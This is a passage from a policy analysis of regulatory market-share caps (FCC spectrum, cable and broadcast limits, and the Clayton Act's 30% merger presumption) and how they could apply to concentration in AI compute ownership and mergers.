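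When the FCC reviewed the rule in 1999, the two original cellular companies in each area still had most of the customers. RCR Wireless' *FCC Keeps Spectrum Cap for Urban Markets* reported that cellular carriers held more than 80% of the national market, and that this persuaded two hesitant commissioners. The FCC kept the 45 MHz cap in cities but allowed 55 MHz in rural areas to encourage carriers to build there. It preferred a fixed limit to reviewing each deal separately, partly because the limit gave carriers more certainty. Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth disagreed, saying antitrust agencies could deal with any abuse. Tom Wheeler, head of the cellular industry's trade association, complained that the cap would deny city carriers the spectrum they needed for third-generation services.

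Nobel (2001) reported in *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream had all reached about 45 MHz in several markets by 2001. Nancy Victory, the Bush administration's chief adviser on telecommunications, urged the FCC to repeal the cap promptly and warned that keeping it could hurt consumers. In November the FCC (2001) announced that it would immediately raise the limit to 55 MHz in all markets and abolish it on 1 January 2003. Even the interim limit allowed three carriers to hold 165 of the 180 MHz, leaving only 15 for a fourth.

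The vote was 3–1. The dissenter, Michael Copps, argued in *Press Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps* (2001) that the FCC should have made a comprehensive finding that repeal was needed. He also said that almost every wireless industry leader had credited the cap with helping the industry develop.

The FCC now reviews each deal separately, using a threshold called the spectrum screen. It adds up the spectrum the buyer would hold in each local market the deal covers. If the total exceeds about a third of the spectrum suitable for mobile service, the FCC examines that market more closely, asking how many other carriers serve it and whether they have enough spectrum to expand. A buyer above the threshold can still win approval, sometimes by agreeing to sell licences.

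When Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004, the FCC's spectrum screen was 70 MHz. The FCC has since raised it as more bands opened to mobile use. A limit set as a share of total spectrum adjusts to new supply better than a fixed number does, but the FCC has to decide which bands are "suitable", and counting an extra band can move a carrier from above the limit to below it.

The FCC still sets firm limits in some auctions. In 2021, when it sold 100 MHz in the 3.45 GHz band, it let no bidder buy more than 40 MHz in any area. Limiting new purchases is easier than capping existing holdings, because the government doesn't have to take spectrum away from large carriers.

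### The 30% limit on cable companies

In the early 1990s most Americans who paid for television got it from a local cable company. Congress worried that the largest companies could make a new channel fail by refusing to carry it. In the Cable Act of 1992 it told the FCC to limit their size so that no operator could "unfairly impede" the flow of programmes to viewers. Congress left the number to the FCC, which chose 30% of subscribers in 1993 but then suspended the rule because a district court had held the law unconstitutional. The rule took effect in 2000, when the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the law.

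The cable subscriber limit that reached the court in 2001 was less strict than it looked. The FCC had rewritten it in 1999 to count satellite customers in the market, so a company with no satellite business could serve almost 37% of cable subscribers. To encourage competition, the FCC also excluded from a company's total any customers it won by laying cable in another operator's territory or served under franchises granted after October 1999, so the limit mainly restricted mergers.

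The FCC justified its 30% cap by estimating the "open field" a new channel needs to survive, meaning the subscribers it could still reach if a large operator turned it down. The FCC calculated this in 1999 and, after losing in court, again in 2008, and arrived at 30% both times.

| Step in the calculation | 1999 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers a new channel needs | 15 million | 19.03 million |
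| All pay-television subscribers | about 80 million | about 96 million |
| Share of the market it needs | 20% (rounded up) | about 20% |
| Share of an operator's customers who receive a typical channel it carries | 50% | 27.42% |
| Open field needed | 40% | 70% |
| Large operators assumed to refuse | two | one |
| Resulting cap | 30% | 30% |

The open field is the market share a channel needs divided by the share of customers who receive it. In 1999 this was 20% divided by 50%, or 40%. Two operators with 30% each could refuse to carry the channel and still leave 40% of the market open to it.

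The cable companies challenged the 1999 version and won in the D.C. Circuit in *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001). The judges took the 40% open field as given and pointed out that a single operator with 60% of subscribers would leave that much open. The FCC had reached 30% only by assuming that the two largest operators would both refuse to carry a channel. It had no evidence that cable companies colluded to do this or were likely to. It argued only that collusion is easier when there are fewer firms, which is true of any industry and does not help to choose between 30% and 60%. The judges also held that if two operators independently refused a channel because neither liked it, this was not "unfair" and the Act gave the FCC no power to prevent it.

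Cable companies choose which channels to carry, so the court treated the cap as a restriction on their speech under the First Amendment. The FCC had to show that the harm the cap was meant to prevent was real and that the cap did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Judge Stephen Williams wrote that constitutional authority to impose some limit did not allow "any limit imaginable."

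The judges also told the FCC to study what gave cable companies market power and explain how that led to the limit it set. An operator whose customers can easily switch to satellite has less power over channels than one with the same share and no competitors. The court did not insist that a cap apply only to firms with market power, and it accepted that an agency may rely on its own predictions.

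The judges were harsher on a second FCC rule in the same case, which barred a cable company from filling more than 40% of its channels with programming from businesses in which it had a stake. They thought the FCC had taken the figure "out of thin air". They wanted it to explain why 50% was too high and 30% too low, though they did not expect it to prove that 40% was better than 39% or 41%.

Consumer groups asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government opposed the request in the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, and the Court declined to take the case.

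In 2008 the FCC corrected the error about collusion by assuming that only one operator would refuse, yet it still arrived at 30%. This was mainly because it cut its estimate of the share of customers who receive a typical channel from 50% to 27.42%. With the updated figures but a 50% share, the open field would have been about 40% and the cap about 60%. The FCC explained that operators now put most new channels in digital packages, which fewer customers bought. In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009), the D.C. Circuit found the drop in this share surprising because cable systems had many more channels to fill than in 1999.

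The judges' main objection was that the FCC had still not accounted for competition from satellite television, which they had told it to do in 2001. Satellite companies' share of subscribers had grown from 18% to 33% in six years, but the FCC's data on how many viewers a channel needs came from 1984 to 2001. The FCC said that adjusting the limit for this competition would be "quite difficult", and argued that few cable customers would switch because switching was costly and satellite companies did not sell internet or telephone service. Comcast pointed to evidence that almost half of satellite customers had previously had cable. The judges held that the difficulty might justify simplifying assumptions but not leaving out such an important variable.

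The court struck the cap down because the FCC had twice failed to justify it and ordinary antitrust law would still apply to cable companies. The court occasionally leaves a faulty rule in place while an agency improves its reasoning, but it refused to do so here. The FCC has not set a new subscriber limit since.

The judges were right that the FCC had ignored cable's largest source of competition. But their standard is hard for any regulator to meet, because an effective cap keeps firms from reaching the size whose effects the regulator has to demonstrate. The FCC had to predict what an operator with 40% or 50% of subscribers would do without any such operator to study.

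The court's reasoning would also make a strict compute cap hard to defend on similar grounds. Suppose a regulator feared that a dominant cloud company could ruin a new AI developer by refusing to rent it chips. A developer using as much compute as OpenAI did at the end of 2025 would need about 9% of the world's chips. If only half of the chips owned by other companies were available to rent, those companies would have to own 18% of the world's chips, which would justify a cap of 82%. Google, the largest owner, has about 25%. To justify a cap near 25%, the regulator would need evidence that several cloud companies were likely to refuse together, or would have to base the rule on some other danger.

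### The 39% cap on television audiences

The FCC has limited national ownership of television stations since 1941, when it allowed each owner no more than three. The limit rose to five stations in 1944, seven in 1954 and twelve in 1984, according to a draft of the repeal order, the FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026). This limit counted a New York station the same as one in a small town, so in 1985 the FCC added a rule that an owner's stations could reach no more than 25% of US television households. In 1996 Congress told the FCC to raise the audience limit to 35% and drop the limit on the number of stations.

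The D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's defence of its 35% cap in 2002 because the agency had not shown that the cap helped competition, diversity or local programming. The next year the FCC concluded that a cap was still necessary for local programming, and chose 45%. Congress then set the cap at 39% in 2004, without deriving the figure from a formula. The 39% limit let Viacom, which owned CBS, and News Corp, which owned Fox, keep their stations, because both had already grown to about 38% or 39%.

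"Reach" means every household in the areas where an owner has a station, whether or not anyone there watches it. An owner can therefore double its ratings without using more of the cap, but buying even the least popular station in a new area adds every household there.

The rule also counts only half the households in a UHF station's market, because UHF signals were weaker than VHF signals in analogue television. An owner with only UHF stations could therefore reach 78% of households under a 39% cap. The switch to digital broadcasting in 2009 removed the UHF disadvantage. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016 but restored it in 2017, arguing that it could not change the discount without reconsidering the cap.

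Under the 2004 law, an owner that exceeded the 39% limit by acquiring another station had two years to get back under it, while an owner that exceeded it through population growth did not have to sell anything. The FCC's rule had a similar effect because the agency calculated reach only when it granted or transferred a licence.

This exemption is much narrower than the one for banks, which can win as many new customers as they like. A television owner can choose to extend its reach only by obtaining more stations, and the cap covered all of them, so the law excused only changes that the owner could not control. A compute cap could likewise excuse a company whose share rose because a rival had retired old chips, but not one that had bought more chips.

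The FCC first set the cap aside for a single merger. Nexstar, the largest owner of US television stations, agreed in 2025 to buy TEGNA, another large owner, for $6.2 billion. With the UHF discount, the merged company would reach 54.5% of households, according to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026). Without the discount, it would reach 80%, according to Free Press's *Trump FCC's Ignores Evidence and the Law, Approves Nexstar's Tegna Takeover* (2026), a statement from a campaign group that opposed the deal. In its order, the FCC emphasised that Nexstar would own less than 15% of the country's full-power stations.

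The FCC's Media Bureau, a staff office, waived the cap and approved the merger on 19 March 2026. The bureau argued that the cap was meant to keep a balance of power between local stations and the national networks, ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC. It argued that a bigger station group would restore that balance, because the networks could now reach viewers through their own streaming services.

The D.C. Circuit dismissed opponents' appeal against the approval in July (Jacobson, 2026, *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal*). The merger still faces challenges from 31 states and the satellite company DirecTV. In November, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard Nexstar's proposal to replace a nationwide injunction with an arrangement that would keep TEGNA's stations separate in 31 markets and integrate the rest (Clough, 2026, *9th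 Circ. Probes Nexstar Plan To Carve Out Tegna Stations*).

The FCC (2026) repealed the cap for everyone on 6 August by two votes to one and will now judge each merger separately. It released the final order on 1 October. Under the order's guidance, as described in Mondaq's *FCC Eliminates National Television Audience Reach Cap* (2026), opponents who expect a merger to reduce local news should compare it with what would probably happen to those stations without the deal, not with an ideal market. A company that wanted to exceed the 39% cap used to have to justify a waiver, but in practice much of the work of producing evidence now falls on a merger's opponents.

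The FCC's power to do this is disputed. The agency argues that Congress only told it to change its own rule to 39%, and that it can change the rule again. It cites the D.C. Circuit's 2002 decision, which noted that Congress could have put the number in the statute itself if it had wanted to prevent the FCC from changing it. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, replied in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2026) that Congress had set the cap and only Congress could change it. The American Television Alliance (2025), a trade group, had argued before the Nexstar decision that the FCC could not even waive the cap.

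The 2004 law also removed the 39% limit from the FCC's periodic reviews of its ownership rules. That could mean Congress wanted the number left unchanged, or only that the FCC no longer had to revisit it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should not defer to agencies on what a law means, so the FCC cannot count on courts accepting its interpretation.

A group of unions and nonprofits asked the Ninth Circuit in late November to overturn the repeal and to suspend it in the meantime (Common Dreams, *Coalition Challenges Trump FCC Repeal Intended to Further Entrench Corporate Media Consolidation*). The American Television Alliance and the cable industry's trade association filed challenges in the D.C. Circuit (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*).

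### Who chooses the number

The FCC needed so much evidence for its cable limit partly because Congress had left the number to the agency. Courts can strike down any agency rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", whether or not it affects speech, but that test does not apply to acts of Congress. Congress chose 10% for banks without a calculation like the FCC's, and the figure has remained in place since 1994. A compute cap written into a statute would avoid the objection that defeated the cable limit in 2009.

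The First Amendment would still apply to a statute that restricted speech. An AI developer might argue that a limit on its models' output resembles a limit on a cable company's audience. The argument would be weaker for a company that only rents out chips, because it does not choose what its customers produce.

Congress may take a long time to update a number written into a statute. It has set the television percentage only twice, in 1996 and 2004. Agencies can act faster, and in 1996 Congress told the FCC to review its telecommunications rules every two years. But the FCC was required to consider only whether competition had made a rule unnecessary, so the reviews were more likely to loosen a limit than to tighten it. The FCC kept the spectrum cap, with some changes, in the first review and decided to drop it in the second.

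## Mergers between compute suppliers: the 30% presumption and its limits

Lawmakers or regulators wrote percentage limits specifically for banks and broadcasters, but US merger law covers every industry, including AI. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids one company to buy another if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The Act sets no percentage, but since 1963 courts have presumed that a merger is unlawful if it gives one company about 30% of a market and makes that market significantly more concentrated.

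### Where the 30% comes from

The 30% figure comes from *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*. Philadelphia National and Girard, the second- and third-largest banks based in the Philadelphia area, planned a merger that would have given them about 36% of the area's deposits. The Justice Department sued to block it, lost at trial, and won in the Supreme Court.

The Court wanted a simpler test than a full economic investigation of every merger. It held that judges must block a merger that produces a firm with an "undue percentage share" of a market and significantly raises concentration, unless evidence shows that competition would not suffer. The justices did not specify the smallest share that would threaten undue concentration, but they were "clear that 30% presents that threat."

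The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the Act. Under *Guideline 1* of their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market with an HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged company a share above 30%.

Both tests require the 100-point rise, so a large company can keep buying small rivals without triggering the presumption. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two shares, so a buyer with *a*% of a market avoids the presumption if its target has no more than 50/*a* percent. Google, with 25% of the world's AI compute, could buy a company that owns up to 2% without triggering it. The Guidelines let the agencies consider a series of small purchases together, but the numerical tests apply to one merger at a time.

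The agencies first used the figures of 1,800 and 100 in 1982, raised them to 2,500 and 200 in 2010, and returned to the lower figures in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Many on the political right disliked the 2023 Guidelines, but Andrew Ferguson, President Trump's choice to chair the FTC, kept them. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) quotes his view that guidelines "work best when there's some stability". The thresholds still stand, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, relies on the 2023 Guidelines as current policy.

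Judges do not have to follow the Guidelines. The law firm Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found that almost all the written opinions citing them did so for principles also found in earlier versions, most prominently the presumption. Some economists object that the agencies gave no evidence for returning to the older thresholds. The Philadelphia merger raised the HHI by roughly 600 points, so it gives only weak support to a presumption that starts at an increase of 100.

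### How companies rebut the presumption

The presumption makes a case easier to bring, but the government can still lose. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit allowed a maker of underground drilling rigs with about 41% of US sales to buy a rival with about 17%. Under the three steps the court described, the government first shows that the merger would concentrate the market, which creates the presumption. The companies then offer evidence that the shares give a misleading picture. If that evidence is good enough, the government must prove harm in some other way.

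The drilling-rig companies succeeded because customers bought only 20 to 40 rigs a year, which made market shares unreliable, and because those customers were sophisticated and asked for competing bids. Cloud companies could make a similar argument, since their largest AI customers are few and well informed, and OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave at once.

Merging companies could also cite *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), in which the Supreme Court allowed a coal merger despite high market shares because the acquired company had already committed most of its coal under long-term contracts and had little left to compete with. A cloud company that has leased out its chips for years ahead could likewise argue that its share overstates its importance to new customers.

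Smaller companies often argue that they need to merge to challenge the leader. This argument failed for Heinz, which wanted to buy Beech-Nut when Gerber had 65% of the US baby-food market. Heinz had 17.4% and Beech-Nut 15.4%, so the merger would have raised the HHI by more than 500 points. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the FTC in 2001, and the companies abandoned the merger. Microsoft and Amazon would face the same difficulty if they proposed to merge to catch up with Google.

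Companies also cannot defend a merger by citing benefits outside the affected market. The Philadelphia banks argued that a larger bank would help the city attract industry, and the Supreme Court answered that judges could not weigh "social or economic debits and credits". A claim that a merger would help the United States stay ahead of China in AI should therefore fail in court, although it might persuade the agencies not to sue.

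### Mergers between the largest owners of compute

The estimated ownership shares at the end of 2025 were 25% for Google, 17.5% for Microsoft, 12.5% for Amazon and 5% for Oracle. The HHI before any merger is between about 1,240 and 1,365. If Google bought Microsoft, the HHI would rise by 2 × 25 × 17.5 = 875 points.

| Merger | Combined share | Rise in HHI | HHI afterwards | Does the presumption apply? |
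|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Microsoft | 42.5% | 875 | 2,115–2,240 | Yes, on both tests |
| Google and Amazon | 37.5% | 625 | 1,865–1,990 | Yes, on both tests |
| Google and Oracle | 30% | 250 | 1,490–1,615 | On the line |
| Microsoft and Amazon | 30% | 438 | 1,680–1,805 | On the line |
| Amazon and Oracle | 17.5% | 125 | 1,365–1,490 | No |

Google and Oracle together would have almost exactly 30%, and the share test requires more than that. Google's own share could be anywhere from about 22% to 27%, so the combined share could be between 27% and 32%. Microsoft and Amazon together would also be at about 30%, and their merger might or might not meet the HHI test.

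The choice of territory would determine whether the presumption applies to the two mergers. In the Philadelphia case, the trial judge measured the banks against the whole northeastern United States, but the Supreme Court reversed and used four counties around the city. If a court left out the roughly 5% of compute that Chinese customers own, because American customers cannot realistically rent it, Google and Oracle would together have about 31.6%, as would Microsoft and Amazon, and the presumption would apply to both mergers.

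### Why market definition decides most cases

A court would probably not accept "all AI chips that companies own" as a market, because an antitrust market consists of things that firms trade. The Guidelines use "products" in that sense. Meta uses most of its chips itself. It has no cloud division, as Epoch AI notes, so a customer unhappy with Google's prices could not rent from Meta instead.

To define a market, the agencies usually imagine that one company controls every product in it and ask whether that company could profitably raise the price by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to a substitute, the agencies add that substitute to the market. For rented AI chips, the main substitute is buying chips. A large developer can do that, as Anthropic's $21 billion order for Google's TPUs shows, but a start-up that needs a few hundred chips for a month probably cannot.

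The results can reverse when the market is defined differently. By the usual industry estimates, Amazon has roughly 28% of worldwide cloud infrastructure revenue, Microsoft 20%, Google 15% and Oracle 3%. On these figures, a merger of Amazon and Oracle would have a 31% share and raise the HHI by 168 points, which triggers the presumption. A merger of Google and Oracle would have 18% and raise the HHI by only 90 points, which does not. When the market was measured by chip ownership, Google and Oracle were the borderline pair, and Amazon and Oracle fell outside the presumption.

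Cloud revenue, however, is a poor guide to AI computing because much of it comes from ordinary storage and web hosting. A market for rented AI chips would be narrower, but no public source gives each company's share of it. A rough estimate assumes that Google rents out half of its chips and that Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave rent out all of theirs. This overstates the amounts for Microsoft and Amazon, which also use chips for their own products. The estimated total is 10.35 million H100e, of which Microsoft has 34%, Google and Amazon 24% each, Oracle 10% and CoreWeave 8%.

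| Market | Google and Microsoft | Google and Oracle | Amazon and Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips owned | 42.5%: presumption | 30%: on the line | 17.5%: none |
| Cloud infrastructure revenue | 35%: presumption | 18%: none | 31%: presumption |
| AI chips rented out (rough) | 58%: presumption | 34%: presumption | 34%: presumption |

The presumption would apply even if Oracle bought CoreWeave, because the HHI for the rented chips is already about 2,470 and the purchase would raise it by about 160 points. But if smaller cloud companies rented out another 3 million H100e, the purchase would raise the HHI by only about 95 points and would not trigger the presumption.

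In the market for AI chips themselves, Nvidia accounts for 65.5% of the compute shipped, so acquiring any rival with a share above about 0.8% would trigger the presumption. The presumption probably would not apply in that market to a merger of Google with Microsoft, which designs few chips, or with Oracle, which designs none.

Whether the presumption applies to a merger of frontier developers also depends on the denominator. OpenAI used about 9% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 6%, so a merged company would have 15%, too little to trigger the presumption. It would have 48% of the 6.1 million H100e that the five leading developers used, and the merger would raise the HHI by about 1,100 points. The second measure seems closer to the options of a customer choosing between frontier models, but it leaves out Chinese developers and smaller companies whose models might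 be good enough for many jobs.

Cases often depend on how broadly the market is defined. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp because he found that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube and so had no monopoly. In February 2026 the Justice Department cleared the merger of Getty Images and Shutterstock, the two largest stock-photography companies, without conditions. Mondaq (2026) attributes this to a view that the market was broader than market shares suggested and that AI image generators were real competitors. Britain's competition agency approved the merger only on condition that Shutterstock's editorial business be sold.

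A percentage written into merger law gives much less certainty than the bank caps do, because Congress fixed the denominator for the bank caps in advance. In a merger case, the government and the companies argue over the denominator after the deal is announced, and each side hires economists to support the market definition that favors it.

### Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm

Share thresholds are of little help in assessing a merger between companies at different stages of a supply chain, known as a vertical merger. The best-known example in AI hardware is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, a British company that designs the basic architecture of processors and licenses it to chipmakers. Arm's designs are in nearly all smartphones and a growing number of data-centre processors. In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from the Japanese investor SoftBank for $40 billion.

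Nvidia sold chips and Arm sold licences, so they had little overlap in any market. If Nvidia has share *a* of a market and Arm has none, the merger raises the HHI by 2 × *a* × 0 = 0, however large *a* is. The merger could not trigger either test.

The FTC sued in December 2021 on a different theory. Many of Nvidia's competitors built their chips on Arm's designs, and Arm was willing to license to all of them because it competed with none. After the merger, Nvidia could have charged rivals more, delayed their access to new designs or given them worse technical support. It could also have learned their plans from confidential information they shared with Arm. The FTC's complaint focused on processors for cloud companies, networking chips for data centres and driver-assistance chips for cars.

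Nvidia would have lost licence fees by driving rivals away from Arm, so the FTC had to explain why Nvidia would want to do so. Withholding a design from a rival is profitable if Nvidia's profit per chip, multiplied by the fraction of the rival's lost customers who buy from Nvidia instead, is greater than the royalty lost on each chip the rival fails to sell. If the royalty is $50 and Nvidia's profit is $500, Nvidia gains when more than one in ten lost customers switch to it. Chip profits are usually much larger than royalties, so the incentive can exist even when few customers switch.

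Nvidia promised to keep licensing Arm's designs on fair terms if it bought the company. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) thought the promise would be hard to enforce, and the British government ordered a fuller investigation that also covered national security. The European Commission had opened an in-depth review, and China's regulator had not approved the deal. Qualcomm, Google and Microsoft reportedly objected too. Nvidia and SoftBank called off the sale in February 2022.

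The opposition kept Arm independent but did not limit Nvidia's position in AI chips, which Nvidia went on to strengthen through its own sales. The outcome also depended on several governments each being able to hold up the deal, and on almost the whole industry using Arm's technology.

For vertical mergers, the agencies say in a footnote to the 2023 Guidelines that they will generally infer that a company has or is close to having monopoly power over an input if its share of that input's market is above 50%. They must still consider whether the merged company could and would use that power against rivals, so the 50% figure is a starting point for an investigation and much weaker than the 30% presumption.

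### AI infrastructure mergers in 2025 and 2026

Few of the large recent mergers in AI infrastructure have involved two companies with big shares of the same market. The clearest example was Hewlett Packard Enterprise's $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks, which makes networking equipment and promotes it for running AI systems. The Justice Department sued in January 2025, arguing that the merged company and Cisco would together have more than 70% of the US market for business wireless networks. The department settled in June, shortly before trial. Hewlett Packard Enterprise agreed to sell a small wireless business and license some of Juniper's software, and completed the purchase in July.

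Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, paid about $35 billion for Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software. The FTC allowed the purchase in May 2025 after the companies agreed to sell the products in which they competed. Ferguson used the settlement to argue that the FTC should prefer such sales to promises about conduct, which it can find "difficult or impossible" to enforce, according to the second-quarter issue of Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

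SoftBank's $6.5 billion purchase of Ampere resembled the Nvidia deal in reverse, because SoftBank still controlled Arm and was buying one of Arm's licensees. Ampere designs data-centre processors using Arm's architecture. The purchase closed in November 2025 after an FTC investigation. Ampere was much smaller than Nvidia, so SoftBank had less reason to harm Arm's other customers.

The most direct attempt to combine compute suppliers failed for commercial reasons. CoreWeave offered about $9 billion in shares for Core Scientific, which leases it data-centre space, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer in October 2025. Google completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cloud-security company, in early 2026 after US and EU regulators approved it without conditions.

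Mondaq concludes that large technology and AI deals that secure inputs, infrastructure, distribution or data have drawn limited in-depth review but no enforcement. Regulators still use vertical theories in some cases. In October 2026 the FTC let the advertising group Publicis buy the data company LiveRamp only if it accepted restrictions on its conduct, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026). But an agency that prefers divestitures has few good remedies for a vertical deal, because the merging companies usually have no overlapping business to sell.

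Some of the most important AI deals were never tested against the 30% presumption, because the buyer hired a start-up's staff and licensed its technology instead of buying the company. Nvidia did this in its $20 billion deal with the chip start-up Groq.

### The US filing rules and who enforces the presumption

The presumption has no effect until somebody sues. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department of large mergers and then wait, usually for 30 days, while staff decide whether to investigate. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a much longer notification form, which took effect in February 2025. It required merging companies to describe the products in which they competed and the supplies that one sold to the other or to its rivals. The FTC estimated that the form would take about three times as long to complete as the old one.

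On 12 February 2026, Texas federal judge Jeremy Kernodle struck down the new rules after a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. The FTC had said the form would help it find harmful mergers, but it could not name one illegal merger that the extra information would have stopped, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In U.S. Merger Enforcement* (2026). The judge also thought it unreasonable to burden every company that files when most mergers raise no concern.

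An appeals court briefly suspended the ruling, then let it take effect on 19 March, according to Mondaq's *Merger Notification Update* (2026). Companies can now use the old form. The FTC has appealed, and both agencies have asked the public which parts of the longer form are worth keeping.

The ruling did not change which mergers companies must report or the thresholds for the presumption. A merger of Google and Microsoft would attract an investigation whichever filing form they used. The loss of information matters more for vertical deals, because staff can learn little about the risk from market shares and have only a month to notice that a target supplies the buyer's competitors.

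Enforcement also depends heavily on who runs the agencies. Gail Slater, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, left on the day of the Texas ruling, and her temporary successor left in June. In July President Trump nominated Adam Candeub, the general counsel of the FCC, to replace her. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* (2026) reports that states and lawmakers are examining several Justice Department decisions after allegations of political interference, and that states and private parties are bringing more cases themselves. Colorado and Washington now require companies to send them some merger filings.

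### The EU's new guidelines

The European Commission reviews large mergers that affect the EU and can prohibit one without first winning in court. It published draft merger guidelines on 30 April 2026 and is due to adopt the final version in the week of 7 December. National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026) gives the draft's five bands for market shares:

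| Market share | Description in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Low |
| 10% to just under 25% | Moderate |
| 25% to just under 40% | Material |
| 40% to just under 50% | High |
| 50% and above | Very high |

Google and Microsoft's combined 42.5% of owned compute would be "high", and Google and Oracle's combined 30% would be "material". These labels do not create a presumption like the American one. The Commission also considers how hard it is for new companies to enter, how intensely firms compete and how the market is changing.

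Under the draft, a merger can harm competition by entrenching a dominant company even if its share barely changes. The EU's General Court endorsed this theory on 9 September 2026, when it upheld a ban on an online hotel-booking company's purchase of a flight-booking company. The merger would have added less than one percentage point to the buyer's share, according to National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026). The theory could matter for a company such as Nvidia, which might strengthen its hold on AI chips by buying software or networking companies that sell no AI chips.

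A new "innovation shield" would protect some purchases of start-ups and research projects from prohibition. For start-ups, the buyer must not be the largest company in the market or a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. The shield would therefore not cover start-up purchases by Nvidia in AI chips, or by Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft, which are all gatekeepers.

The Commission also wants to make room for larger European companies. Its draft has 15 pages on efficiencies from mergers, up from two, and accepts benefits to society at large, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Merger Guidelines Signal An Evolution In EU Merger Control*. The US Supreme Court refused to consider benefits of that kind in the Philadelphia case. In the EU, companies must still prove the benefits they claim, and courts can review the Commission's decisions.

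Tommaso Valletti, formerly the Commission's chief competition economist, fears that economic consultancies will send so many submissions that "regulators will be overwhelmed", The Business Times reports in *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China*. Anna Lyle-Smythe, a competition lawyer at Slaughter and May, expects that appeals to European scale will not be enough when two direct competitors merge. The change may not matter much for compute, because no owner outside the five hyperscalers appears to have more than 4.3% of the world's AI chips. Two European cloud companies could therefore merge and still have a "low" share worldwide.

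### Failing firms and an AI bust

Companies can also defend a merger by showing that the target is about to fail. The Supreme Court accepted this defence in 1930, on the reasoning that buying a company that will disappear anyway does less harm than letting it close. Under the 2023 Guidelines, the companies must meet three conditions:

- The target probably cannot pay its debts now or in the near future. Losses or falling sales are not enough.
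- It has little or no prospect of reorganising successfully through bankruptcy.
- It has made a good-faith search and found no other reasonable buyer that would do less harm to competition.

The FTC applied the third condition strictly to Fairfield Medical Center, a struggling Ohio hospital that agreed in 2025 to sell itself to a local competitor, OhioHealth. FTC staff pressed Fairfield to look for other buyers, and the deal collapsed. Fairfield had operating losses of more than $37 million that year, but it then received several offers. In September 2026, Adena Health, which had no hospital in the area, announced that it would buy Fairfield.

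Ferguson and another commissioner, Mark Meador, said afterwards that a failing company should look for a reasonable offer above its liquidation value, even if a competitor would pay more. This approach is almost the reverse of the least-cost rule that helped JPMorgan buy First Republic.

Tom Wheeler, who opposed the spectrum cap as a lobbyist in 1999 and later chaired the FCC, thinks many AI companies may soon fail at once. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he warned that a railroad-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The American railroads are a reasonable precedent. After the panic of 1893, companies with about a quarter of the country's track went into receivership. Bankers, most famously J. P. Morgan, reorganised and combined many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track.

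Others expect something similar in AI. Mint's opinion column *Meta's Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) predicted that a loss of confidence could lead to a fire sale of start-ups to the largest technology companies. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, argues that earlier infrastructure booms spread their benefits widely but that AI lacks the conditions for this, whether the boom lasts or ends in consolidation. It concedes that freely available models might still help outsiders build on what is left.

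The share thresholds would not prevent much of this consolidation. If CoreWeave failed and Google bought its chips, Google would have 29.3% of owned compute, and the HHI would rise by 215 points but stay below 1,800. Google would not need the failing-firm defence in that market, but the presumption would apply in the roughly defined market for rented chips, where the two would have a combined 32%. Most other owners are smaller than CoreWeave, and the hyperscalers could divide them among themselves through purchases that each add fewer than 100 points to the HHI.

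Blocking such purchases is risky because a company may close while regulators look for a better buyer. The danger is serious for an AI developer, because its researchers can leave within weeks, and it cannot serve customers or train its next model if it cannot pay for compute. A search like Fairfield's could leave very little to sell.

The danger is smaller for a company that mainly owns data centres. Its chips still work after it goes bankrupt, and creditors have a strong incentive to sell them to someone who will run them. Creditors can also sell the chips in separate lots, which is hard to do with a hospital. Capacity would disappear only if nobody could cover the cost of electricity and upkeep, or if the chips sat idle long enough to become obsolete. Regulators could therefore insist on a wider sale without destroying much compute, provided that smaller buyers could still borrow money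 during a crash.

Regulators also have reason to doubt predictions of failure, because some companies that said they were about to collapse have recovered after the agencies' objections ended their mergers. Mondaq expects such "miraculous recoveries" to make officials more sceptical. But a company's recovery in a healthy industry may not be a good guide to what happens when investors abandon a whole sector.

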